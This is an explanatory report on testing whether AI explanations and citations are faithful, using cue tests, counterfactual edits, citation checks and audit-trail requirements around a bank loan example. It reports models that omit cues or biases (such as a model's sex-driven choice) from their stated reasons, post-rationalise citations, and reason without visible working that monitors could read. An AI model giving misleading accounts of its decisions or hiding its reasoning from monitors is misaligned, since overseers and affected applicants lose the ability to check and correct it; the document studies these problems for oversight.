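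To reveal whether a model's stated reasons drove its answer, tests change the model's input and compare its behaviour with what those reasons implied. Comparing the model's explanation with an expert's, which is part of the LExT score (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, *LExT*, 2025), wouldn't reveal this, because the expert can't see what drove the model either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit a model's explanations of itself, partly because the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. That is a good reason to distrust a verdict from a single run, but a tester can run each input many times.

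### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue. The score is the share of these switches for which the explanation mentions the cue.

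In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the test by planting suggested answers and positional patterns in prompts. Models followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six types of cue on models that write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't more reliable.

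In *Lie to Me*, Young tested the same six types of cue on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 exam-style questions. The models' rates of mentioning the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Models mentioned a cue about consistency with an earlier answer 35.5% of the time, and a cue about an authority's opinion 53.9% of the time.

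These rates depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For authority cues, agreement between classifiers fell as low as a kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance level), so that measurement is hardly reliable.

The companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searches for keywords separately in the model's reasoning and in the answer that a user would see. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the cue pointed to:

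| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the cue** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits the cue** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The gap between reasoning and answer was largest in some of the biggest models. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the reasoning texts contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did. If the bank's system behaved like this, an auditor who read only the refusal letter would miss most of the influences that appear in the reasoning.

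Young suggests this may be a side effect of training that rewards only the answer. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. The keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words about a science question. For authority cues, the keyword search found a mention in 97.6% of cases, while the language model that judged the reasoning in *Lie to Me* produced a figure of 53.9%. This may be partly because a text can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The count also includes cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the cue and so had nothing to mention.

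If a cue changed a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted something that mattered. But mentioning the cue doesn't make an explanation complete, because it may still omit influences that nobody planted. A good result with one cue also doesn't show that the model would mention others. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a bank tested its model using professors' opinions as cues, it couldn't infer from the results that the model would mention a postcode.

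Cue tests also work only on models that fall for the cue. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that cue tests lose their signal as models improve. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The models Young tested still chose the cued wrong option in about 30% of some 35,000 responses. But if a model ignores every planted cue, the tester has nothing to score, and the model's explanations could still be wrong about ordinary inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no cue by looking for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time.

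### Predicting the next answer

A faithful explanation should help a reader work out what the model would do with a slightly different application. Mayne and colleagues turn this into a measurement, and for the loan system it would go as follows:

1. The bank's model recommends refusal and writes its reasons.
2. The tester picks a similar application that differs in one or two facts.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original application, the refusal and the new application, and predicts the recommendation for the new one.
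4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the written reasons in front of it.
5. The tester runs the new application through the bank's model and checks both predictions.

Over many applications, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanations. Mayne and colleagues combine the two figures into the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

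If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this approach counterfactual simulation and distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. Forward simulation is too easy here, since a paragraph about excessive debt reveals that the model recommended refusal.

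Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from tables of facts about people, like those in a loan application, and the tasks included predicting heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. Every model's explanations improved the accuracy of predictions. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that written reasons contain information about how a model decides.

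The gain is weaker evidence that models can report on their own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which the researchers take as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from a model that had seen only the case and the answer produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so the NSG mostly measures how informative a sensible explanation of the answer would be, whoever wrote it.

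Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A loan officer who read an explanation like that would have no reason to suspect that sex had affected the decision.

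However, hidden bias doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the new case differed in education or occupation, but changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Randomness doesn't explain much either. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be fully predictable, but for gemma-3-27B-it, perfect knowledge of the model's usual answers would have allowed a gain of 91%, while its explanations achieved 35%.

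Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test on unusual behaviours and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five different predictors did no better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B than with the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves didn't consistently help, and the trained models' confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the type of task. If so, the favourable results may hold for a loan system that reads a form with forty fields, but it would be risky to extend them to one that reads letters and bank statements.

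It isn't clear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. The two tests measure different things. An edit that changes the answer identifies one fact the answer depended on, but a model could find such an edit every time without disclosing the other facts behind the answer.

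Prediction tests can also miss the influence of a single fact, such as the applicant's postcode. If each altered application differs from hers in two of the forty facts, chosen at random, only one in twenty will have a different postcode. An explanation that hides the postcode's influence could mislead every reader of those applications and still lower prediction accuracy by at most five percentage points. Someone who suspects that a particular fact influenced the decision has to change that fact deliberately.

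### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. If the explanations were right, the model should still have preferred the younger candidate, now a man. Instead, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned sex.

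Their method applies the same idea to every concept in a question, where a concept is a piece of information such as the candidates' ages, however many words it takes up. A helper model lists the concepts and writes versions of the question in which one of them has changed or disappeared. The researchers put each version to the model under test 50 times and calculate two quantities:

- **Measured effect:** how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. The unit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
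- **Stated importance:** the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between how much each concept affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it. The score approaches 1 when the explanations mostly cite concepts that had large effects and is negative when they mostly cite concepts that had little effect. Estimates from 50 answers are noisy, so a statistical model pools information from similar concepts and questions.

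On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, but the uncertainty is too great to conclude much from that. On the bias questions, the 90% intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

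The results for individual concepts are more informative than the overall scores. In one medical question, about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor could do much more with that finding than with Claude's score for the question, which was −0.27.

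A good score can even hide an influence that an auditor is looking for. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-3.5's answers, 0.28 compared with 0.37 for the tasks they were doing, but only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth. The score was still 0.72, because the explanations always cited the tasks, which had the largest effect, and hardly ever cited the bake sale, which had almost none. Claude's score of 0.45 on the same question is even less informative. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, so the effects varied too little to correlate with stated importance, and the score must depend heavily on the pooling with other questions.

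Matton and colleagues also report that the helper model sometimes makes mistakes and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, as debt and monthly repayments were in the deletion tests.

### The same applicant at another address

The bank's auditor can use this method without the helper model, since she already knows which concept she suspects. She runs the applicant's file through the language model 100 times, and it recommends refusal 80 times. Then she changes only the postcode, to another plausible one, and runs the file another 100 times. For comparison, she does the same with debt and with credit history, each time substituting a somewhat more favourable value. She also counts how many explanations cite each fact as a reason. Suppose she gets these results:

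| Fact changed | Refusals in 100 runs (originally 80) | Measured effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 35 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Credit history | 60 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Debt relative to income | 70 | 0.03 | 95% |

The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.98, close to the worst possible score. The auditor hardly needs this score to see the problem, because moving the applicant to another district cut the refusals by more than half and no explanation mentioned where she lived. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15 refusals, and this gap is 45.

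Each reason the bank gave her is true, since debt and credit history did have some effect, but the reasons leave out the postcode. A cue test would probably have missed this, because a postcode isn't a planted hint, and a prediction test would have made it hard to notice among thirty-nine other facts. The auditor found it because she specifically suspected the postcode. If the model had relied on the applicant's first name instead, her results would have looked fine.

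If refusals had fallen only from 80 to 75, the auditor couldn't have concluded that location was unimportant, because the file may contain other clues to where the applicant lives, such as an employer's address or the branch that took the application. To test location, she would have had to change all the clues together, which would no longer test the postcode by itself. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement values, so she should try several postcodes and several debt amounts before ranking postcode against debt.

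### Written reasoning as a record

Banks that use language models may want to store the model's written reasoning in the audit trail as the account of how it reached each recommendation. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while earlier models could do so for problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training and some changes in model design.

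A loan decision takes far less reasoning than 40 minutes of mathematics, so a current model could plausibly reach one without writing down any of the factors that affected it. The stored text is still worth keeping because it often mentions influences that the letter leaves out, but it may not show how the model decided. To check this later, the auditor would need the original application, the exact model version and its settings, so that she could change the postcode and run the model again.

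## Tracing statements back to their sources

Suppose a search program finds a loan applicant's payslips, her credit report and the bank's lending policy. The bank's language model reads these along with her application form, then writes a memo for the loan officer with numbered citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. One sentence of the memo reads, "The bank's policy limits repayments to 40% of income [3]."

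The officer can ask whether document 3 exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it influenced what the model wrote. These questions need different tests because a real document may not support the sentence, and a document that supports it may not have influenced it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also asks whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a lending policy that the bank replaced in 2019 could pass the other three tests but be inadequate because it is out of date.

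### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots often invented references. Systems that search before they answer seem to do so much less, at least in medicine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical questions and tools for searching medical databases, then checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. A language model judged that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim. The figure was 10.6% with a judge from another model family, and Jeong has not yet compared either judge with medical experts. One agent reported, roughly correctly, that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91% effective, but cited an eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine. Models still invent references in mathematics. Jeong quotes a 2026 finding that they had fabricated almost 54% of the references in their mathematical writing.

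Checking that a tool's references exist doesn't show that they support its claims. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions with references. They gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in its answers. They found no confirmed fabricated references and attribution errors in three abstracts, but they state that they didn't assess whether the references support the tool's clinical claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations of OpenEvidence, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations.

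### Counting supported statements

The usual standard for support is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues formalised. A statement meets this standard if a reader of the source would agree that the statement holds according to that source. The statement doesn't have to be true. If the credit report lists a debt that the applicant has already repaid, a memo repeating the error still meets the standard.

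Two figures summarise how well a whole text does. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have proper support from their citations. Here is the count for a memo with five statements:

| Statement in the memo | Citations | Citations that help support it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her income is €2,000 a month | 1 | 1 | Yes |
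| Her oldest credit account is 14 months old | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Her employer is cutting staff | 1 | 0 | No |
| Repayments take 45% of her income | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The policy limit is 40% | 0 | 0 | No |

Four of the six citations do their job, so precision is 67%. Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%.

The row on repayments shows how much the scores depend on the counting rule. The payslip gives her income and the credit report gives her repayments of €900, so a reader needs both to calculate the 45%. A checker that considers one document at a time would reject both citations, lowering precision to 33% and recall to 40% for the same memo.

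Either figure is also easy to inflate alone. If the model kept only the citation for her income, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 20%. Padding an answer with harmless citations can also raise average precision, even when the one fact the reader wanted has no source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spent in a coma. The answer cited documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing to the question, but cited none for "three months".

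### SourceCheckup and newer rates

Counting by hand is slow, especially when the reader has to be a doctor. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automated the work with a pipeline named SourceCheckup:

1. The pipeline generates medical questions like those that people ask online.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
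3. The pipeline splits each answer into separate statements.
4. A language model checks every statement against the sources.

*Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an earlier version of the method. It reports the share of links that work, the share of statements with support, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. A statement passes if any source in the same answer supports it, even one cited for something else. This is more lenient than citation recall, so a reader who follows the link beside a statement may find support less often than the score suggests.

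The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Its credibility depends on the automated check in step 4, so the researchers compared that check with doctors' judgements. In the earlier version, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, the doctors agreed with each other less often than that.

The models in the study are now old, so their scores are of historical interest. Between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements had been scattered at random through answers of five statements each, only about 17% of answers would have had none, but just over half had none. So unless the answers were very short, the unsupported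 statements must have been concentrated in some of them, and the average is a poor guide to any one answer. A hurried reader would miss some of the mistakes. In the earlier study, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only the other type.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and checked whether cited sources supported the statements in the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. Their classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. When people rechecked 100 statements, they agreed with the classifier on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they judged the statement supported and the classifier had marked it unsupported. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and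 colleagues estimate that 56.7% had support. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that was not on any of the cited pages.

Even the corrected figure covers only about half of the text, because the researchers could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which are left out of any rate based only on cited statements. The riskiest questions were also the most likely to get an overview without any sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

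The overviews' medical accuracy, which a language model graded against criteria written by doctors, was unrelated to how well their citations supported them. This can happen because a cited page may be wrong or out of date, and a sentence may be correct even if its citation doesn't support it. So a bank couldn't use citation recall as a proxy for whether its memos are accurate.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) asked reviewers to rate the support for answers about cancer patients separately from whether the answers were correct. Where support was incomplete, the reviewer recorded whether the system had found the right document but misused it, had failed to find it, or could not have found it because the record didn't contain the information. When a citation fails, the same distinction would help the bank decide whether to repair the model, the search program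 or the file.

Exact quotes make claims easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed their clinical claims with a citation and a word-for-word quote. On the strictest count, GPT-5.4 did so for 98.3% of its claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 50.1%. A program can instantly confirm that a quote appears in the document. The officer must still judge whether the quote supports the claim, but can do so by reading one sentence instead of twelve pages.

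### Whether a citation checker works on other documents

Most of these rates come from automated checkers, so the checkers' mistakes carry over into the rates. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models as judges on a deliberately hard set of citations, of which 98.4% had working links but only 18.4% supported the claim. The judges' F1 scores for detecting support, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, but were too uncertain to show that any judge was better than another. GPT-5-mini ranked first at recognising whether a source was relevant but fourth at recognising whether it supported the claim.

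Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, asked whether an automatic scorer that works on one set of documents also works on another. They ran eight scorers on datasets in which people had labelled whether the evidence supported each statement. The figures below are the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The entailment model predicts whether one text implies another, BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, and MiniCheck was built for fact-checking.

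| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but performed close to chance on LFQA. It was also the best on HAGRID, so long answers alone don't explain its poor result on LFQA. Ding and colleagues suspect that long evidence may matter, but they couldn't separate its effect from other differences between the datasets. None of the eight worked on ExpertQA.

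Choosing a scorer by its average on past datasets didn't help either. The scorer with the best average on three datasets fell short of the best scorer on a fourth by 0.172 on average, and it did worse than always using the entailment model. MiniCheck was the safest scorer to use on every dataset, with an average shortfall of 0.044.

Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model used as a judge, avoided the collapses and scored between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. A second model can't replace human labellers either. When two leading models from different companies labelled 160 items, they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

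A bank that buys a citation checker with a high published score therefore knows rather little about how well the checker will work on payslips and lending policies. To find out, the bank would have to label a sample of its own memos by hand and test the checker on them, much as Agnoli and colleagues did with 100 statements.

### Whether the source influenced the answer

A language model can often answer from what it learned in training, without using its documents. If it then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is a post-rationalisation, like reasons a model writes after settling on an answer. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was in the model's input, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Some systems cannot meet all three because they write the answer before searching for sources.

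When a statement in a memo matches the document it cites, an officer checking that statement hardly needs to know whether the model used the document. The difference matters when the document changes. Suppose the model absorbed a 40% limit from the many lending guides in its training data, and the bank's policy also sets the limit at 40%. The citation looks perfect. If the bank then lowers its limit to 35%, the memos will still give 40% and link to a policy that no longer supports it.

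The most direct measure of influence is the counterfactual attribution score, which Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, defines for a document d and a claim c:

score(d, c) = P(c with d present) − P(c with d removed)

If the model states the 40% limit with probability 0.92 when it has the policy and 0.90 when it doesn't, the score is 0.02. The policy supports the claim, but the model would almost always have made it anyway. Guo counts a document as a cause only if its score is above 0.15. An auditor with access to the model can read the probabilities from its output scores. Without access, she can estimate them from repeated runs, as she did for the postcode, but a difference of two in 100 runs could easily be due to chance.

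Guo reports that the score identified the responsible documents with 87.2% precision, compared with 70.4% for the better of two rival methods. The thesis also divides an "18.9-point gap" among three causes, including redundant documents. It describes this gap as the lead over the best rival, but by its own figures that lead is 16.8 points, and 18.9 is the difference between two scores of the same method. The breakdown is therefore hard to interpret, though redundancy is certainly a problem, as a small example shows.

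### When duplicates hide the influence

Suppose the search program returns the lending policy and a copy of it from the staff intranet. The auditor removes each one alone, then both. The last two columns give the probability that the model's output includes the 40% limit in the two situations she wants to tell apart.

| Removed | If the model relies on the documents | If the model relies on memory |
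|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The policy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The intranet copy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Each document alone gets a score of 0.02 in both situations. Only deleting both documents together distinguishes the two situations, with a drop of 0.77 in one and 0.03 in the other. Debt and repayments masked each other's effects in the same way when the engineer deleted inputs from the scoring model. Testing joint deletions is easy with two documents, but twenty documents form 190 pairs, and the limit might also appear in a training slide or an email that nobody thinks of as a copy.

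Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well deleting passages reveals whether a claim came from documents or from memory. On a scale where 0.50 is guessing, deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and deleting all the passages did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. Their explanation is that deletion measures how much a passage adds to a claim's likelihood, so a claim with other support, in the documents or in memory, loses little likelihood wherever it came from.

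### Changing the fact instead of deleting it

Abbas and colleagues used a neater intervention to get the correct answers for that test. They took a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false date, the model had used the passages. If the original date appeared again, the model had answered from memory. Duplicates don't distort the result, because every copy is changed. The bank's auditor could change 40% to 35% throughout the file and see which figure appears in the memo.

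In the main test, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% in the largest. It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than the largest Qwen model, so model family matters as well as size. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore could not use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim came from.

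These rates depend on how the passages are edited. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when dates were moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they were moved by more than a century. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a model can reject an absurd date, and the test would count this as answering from memory. An early version of the test also left the titles unedited, so a passage with 2029 in its text could still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date and the true one and flagged the source as seemingly wrong.

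Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checks of support cannot detect this problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment is odd evidence for it. After the edit, none of the passages contained the date a model had memorized, so a competent checker should have detected the contradiction. The entailment models they used scored no better than chance. This seems to reflect the weakness that Ding and colleagues found in such checkers more than a limit that applies to every checker.

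The most useful result for the bank is that the model relied on memory more often when it could produce the value without the passages. The researchers tested this by giving the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions with no passages. Where it could produce the value, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% where it couldn't. No public model has memorised this applicant's salary, so a correct salary in the memo almost certainly came from the file. Statements about credit law, usual lending limits or a large employer's finances are much more likely to come from memory, and an auditor with limited time should test those first.

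### One citation in seven

Another way to test a citation is to see whether adding text to a different passage changes it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) improves a test by Wallat and colleagues. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence, add them to the end of a passage the model didn't cite, and ask the question again. The passage that supports the sentence is still there, so a model that cites by meaning should keep the same citation.

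When asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved in these shares of cases:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved |
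|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but across all three, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, which is closer to one in eight. The rate on web pages is far lower. The researchers themselves warn against quoting a rate from one collection of documents as a property of the model.

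They also ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from this model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. The rewards depended mainly on the final answer and never on whether the citation pointed to the passage the answer was based on, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

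They improved the test mainly by adding a control, which asked the same question without the planted words. The control revealed a flaw in one variant, which planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any later citation of that passage as a failure gave apparent failure rates of 79% to 90%. But the model also cited the passage in every case without the planted words, so these rates resulted entirely from how the researchers had chosen the passage. Wallat and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models had post-rationalised up to 57% of citations, used no such control. Their figure comes from a different and much larger model, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that citations have become more faithful.

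"Unfaithful" is a strong word for what this test detects. The passage contains the planted words, so a model told to answer only from its passages can cite it without breaking the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. A citation that moves shows that planted words can draw the model to a different passage, but the original citation, to the article on Heath Ledger, may still have been faithful. The model may also have post-rationalised a citation that doesn't move, if it already knew the answer and chose the passage that matched best.

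In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other to see what made it add a citation. Whether a name in the question also appeared in the document strongly affected whether the model cited it. The internal activity that represented the answer was not among the main influences. This makes it more plausible that the model can produce an answer through one process and a citation through another, though the study doesn't estimate how often that happens.

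Post-rationalisation has more chances to occur in systems that search and write in several rounds. Guo proves that if it occurs at a rate of 10% in each of five rounds, there are systems on which any attribution method must be wrong at least 41% of the time. The proof concerns systems constructed to defeat attribution, so attribution may be much more accurate on ordinary ones. All of these tests also require the bank to have stored the documents that the search program retrieved, so that the auditor can edit them.

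### Tracing an output to training data

If the 40% limit came from the model's memory, we can then ask which training data put it there. We can ask the same about the bank's original scoring model. If the bank trained it on, say, 200,000 past loans, we can ask which of those loans made it score this applicant as a bad risk.

Influence methods estimate, for each past loan in the training data, how much the applicant's score would have changed if the bank had left that loan out and retrained the model. Measuring this directly would require training the model 200,000 times, once without each loan. Influence methods instead approximate the change from the existing model, typically by comparing how training on the past loan and on the new application would each shift the model's weights.

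The approximation can be poor, so researchers test it with the linear datamodelling score, introduced in 2023 alongside an attribution method called TRAK. They train new models on many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the loans. For each subset, they add up the influence estimates of its loans to predict how the model trained on it will score the applicant relative to the other new models. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the new models' actual scores, usually averaged over many applicants.

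With only four subsets, the calculation would look like this:

| Subset | Sum of influence estimates | Rank | Actual refusal score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.74 | 3 |

The estimates put subsets 1 and 3 in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 would mean no relation.

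This test is better than most in the field because it compares the estimates with the effects of actually changing the training data. However, it compares only ranks, so estimates that are all ten times too large would score just as well. It also uses sums over thousands of loans, and a method can predict those sums well while being wrong about the single loan at the top of its list. Adding up the estimates assumes that examples act independently. Duplicates are again a problem, because leaving out one of two identical loans may change almost nothing even though leaving out both changes a lot. The test also requires training many models, so researchers mostly run it on small ones. A good result on a small model is only indirect evidence about a large language model, whose training data the bank probably can't see anyway.

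Searching the training data for matching text takes far less computation than measuring influence. Wallat and colleagues mention one such measure, the QUIP-Score, which compares short runs of words in a model's output with the text it was trained on. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written anything different without them. The phrase "high debt relative to income" must appear in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would not change the model's output. A document can also influence the output without matching it, as when a model learns a lending rule from a German textbook and states it in English.

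A match can still matter when the source's influence estimate is zero. For example, the bank would have a privacy problem if the memo reproduced a paragraph from another customer's file word for word.

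## Measuring whether an audit trail can reconstruct a decision

A year after the refusal, the applicant disputes it and an outside auditor visits the bank. The auditor wants to change the postcode and rerun the system, but the bank has since retrained the model and revised its lending policy. Her findings will therefore depend on what the bank stored at the time of the decision.

Reconstructability is how far an outsider can work out from the stored records what the decision was, how it came about and who made it. For this refusal, the audit trail would need to contain:

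- the forty facts as the model received them, with the source and date of each
- the exact version of the model and of its training data, and any settings that affect its output
- the 20% limit as it stood that day
- the system's output, meaning the 31% estimate, the recommendation and the reasons on the screen
- what the loan officer did, and under whose login
- the time of each step

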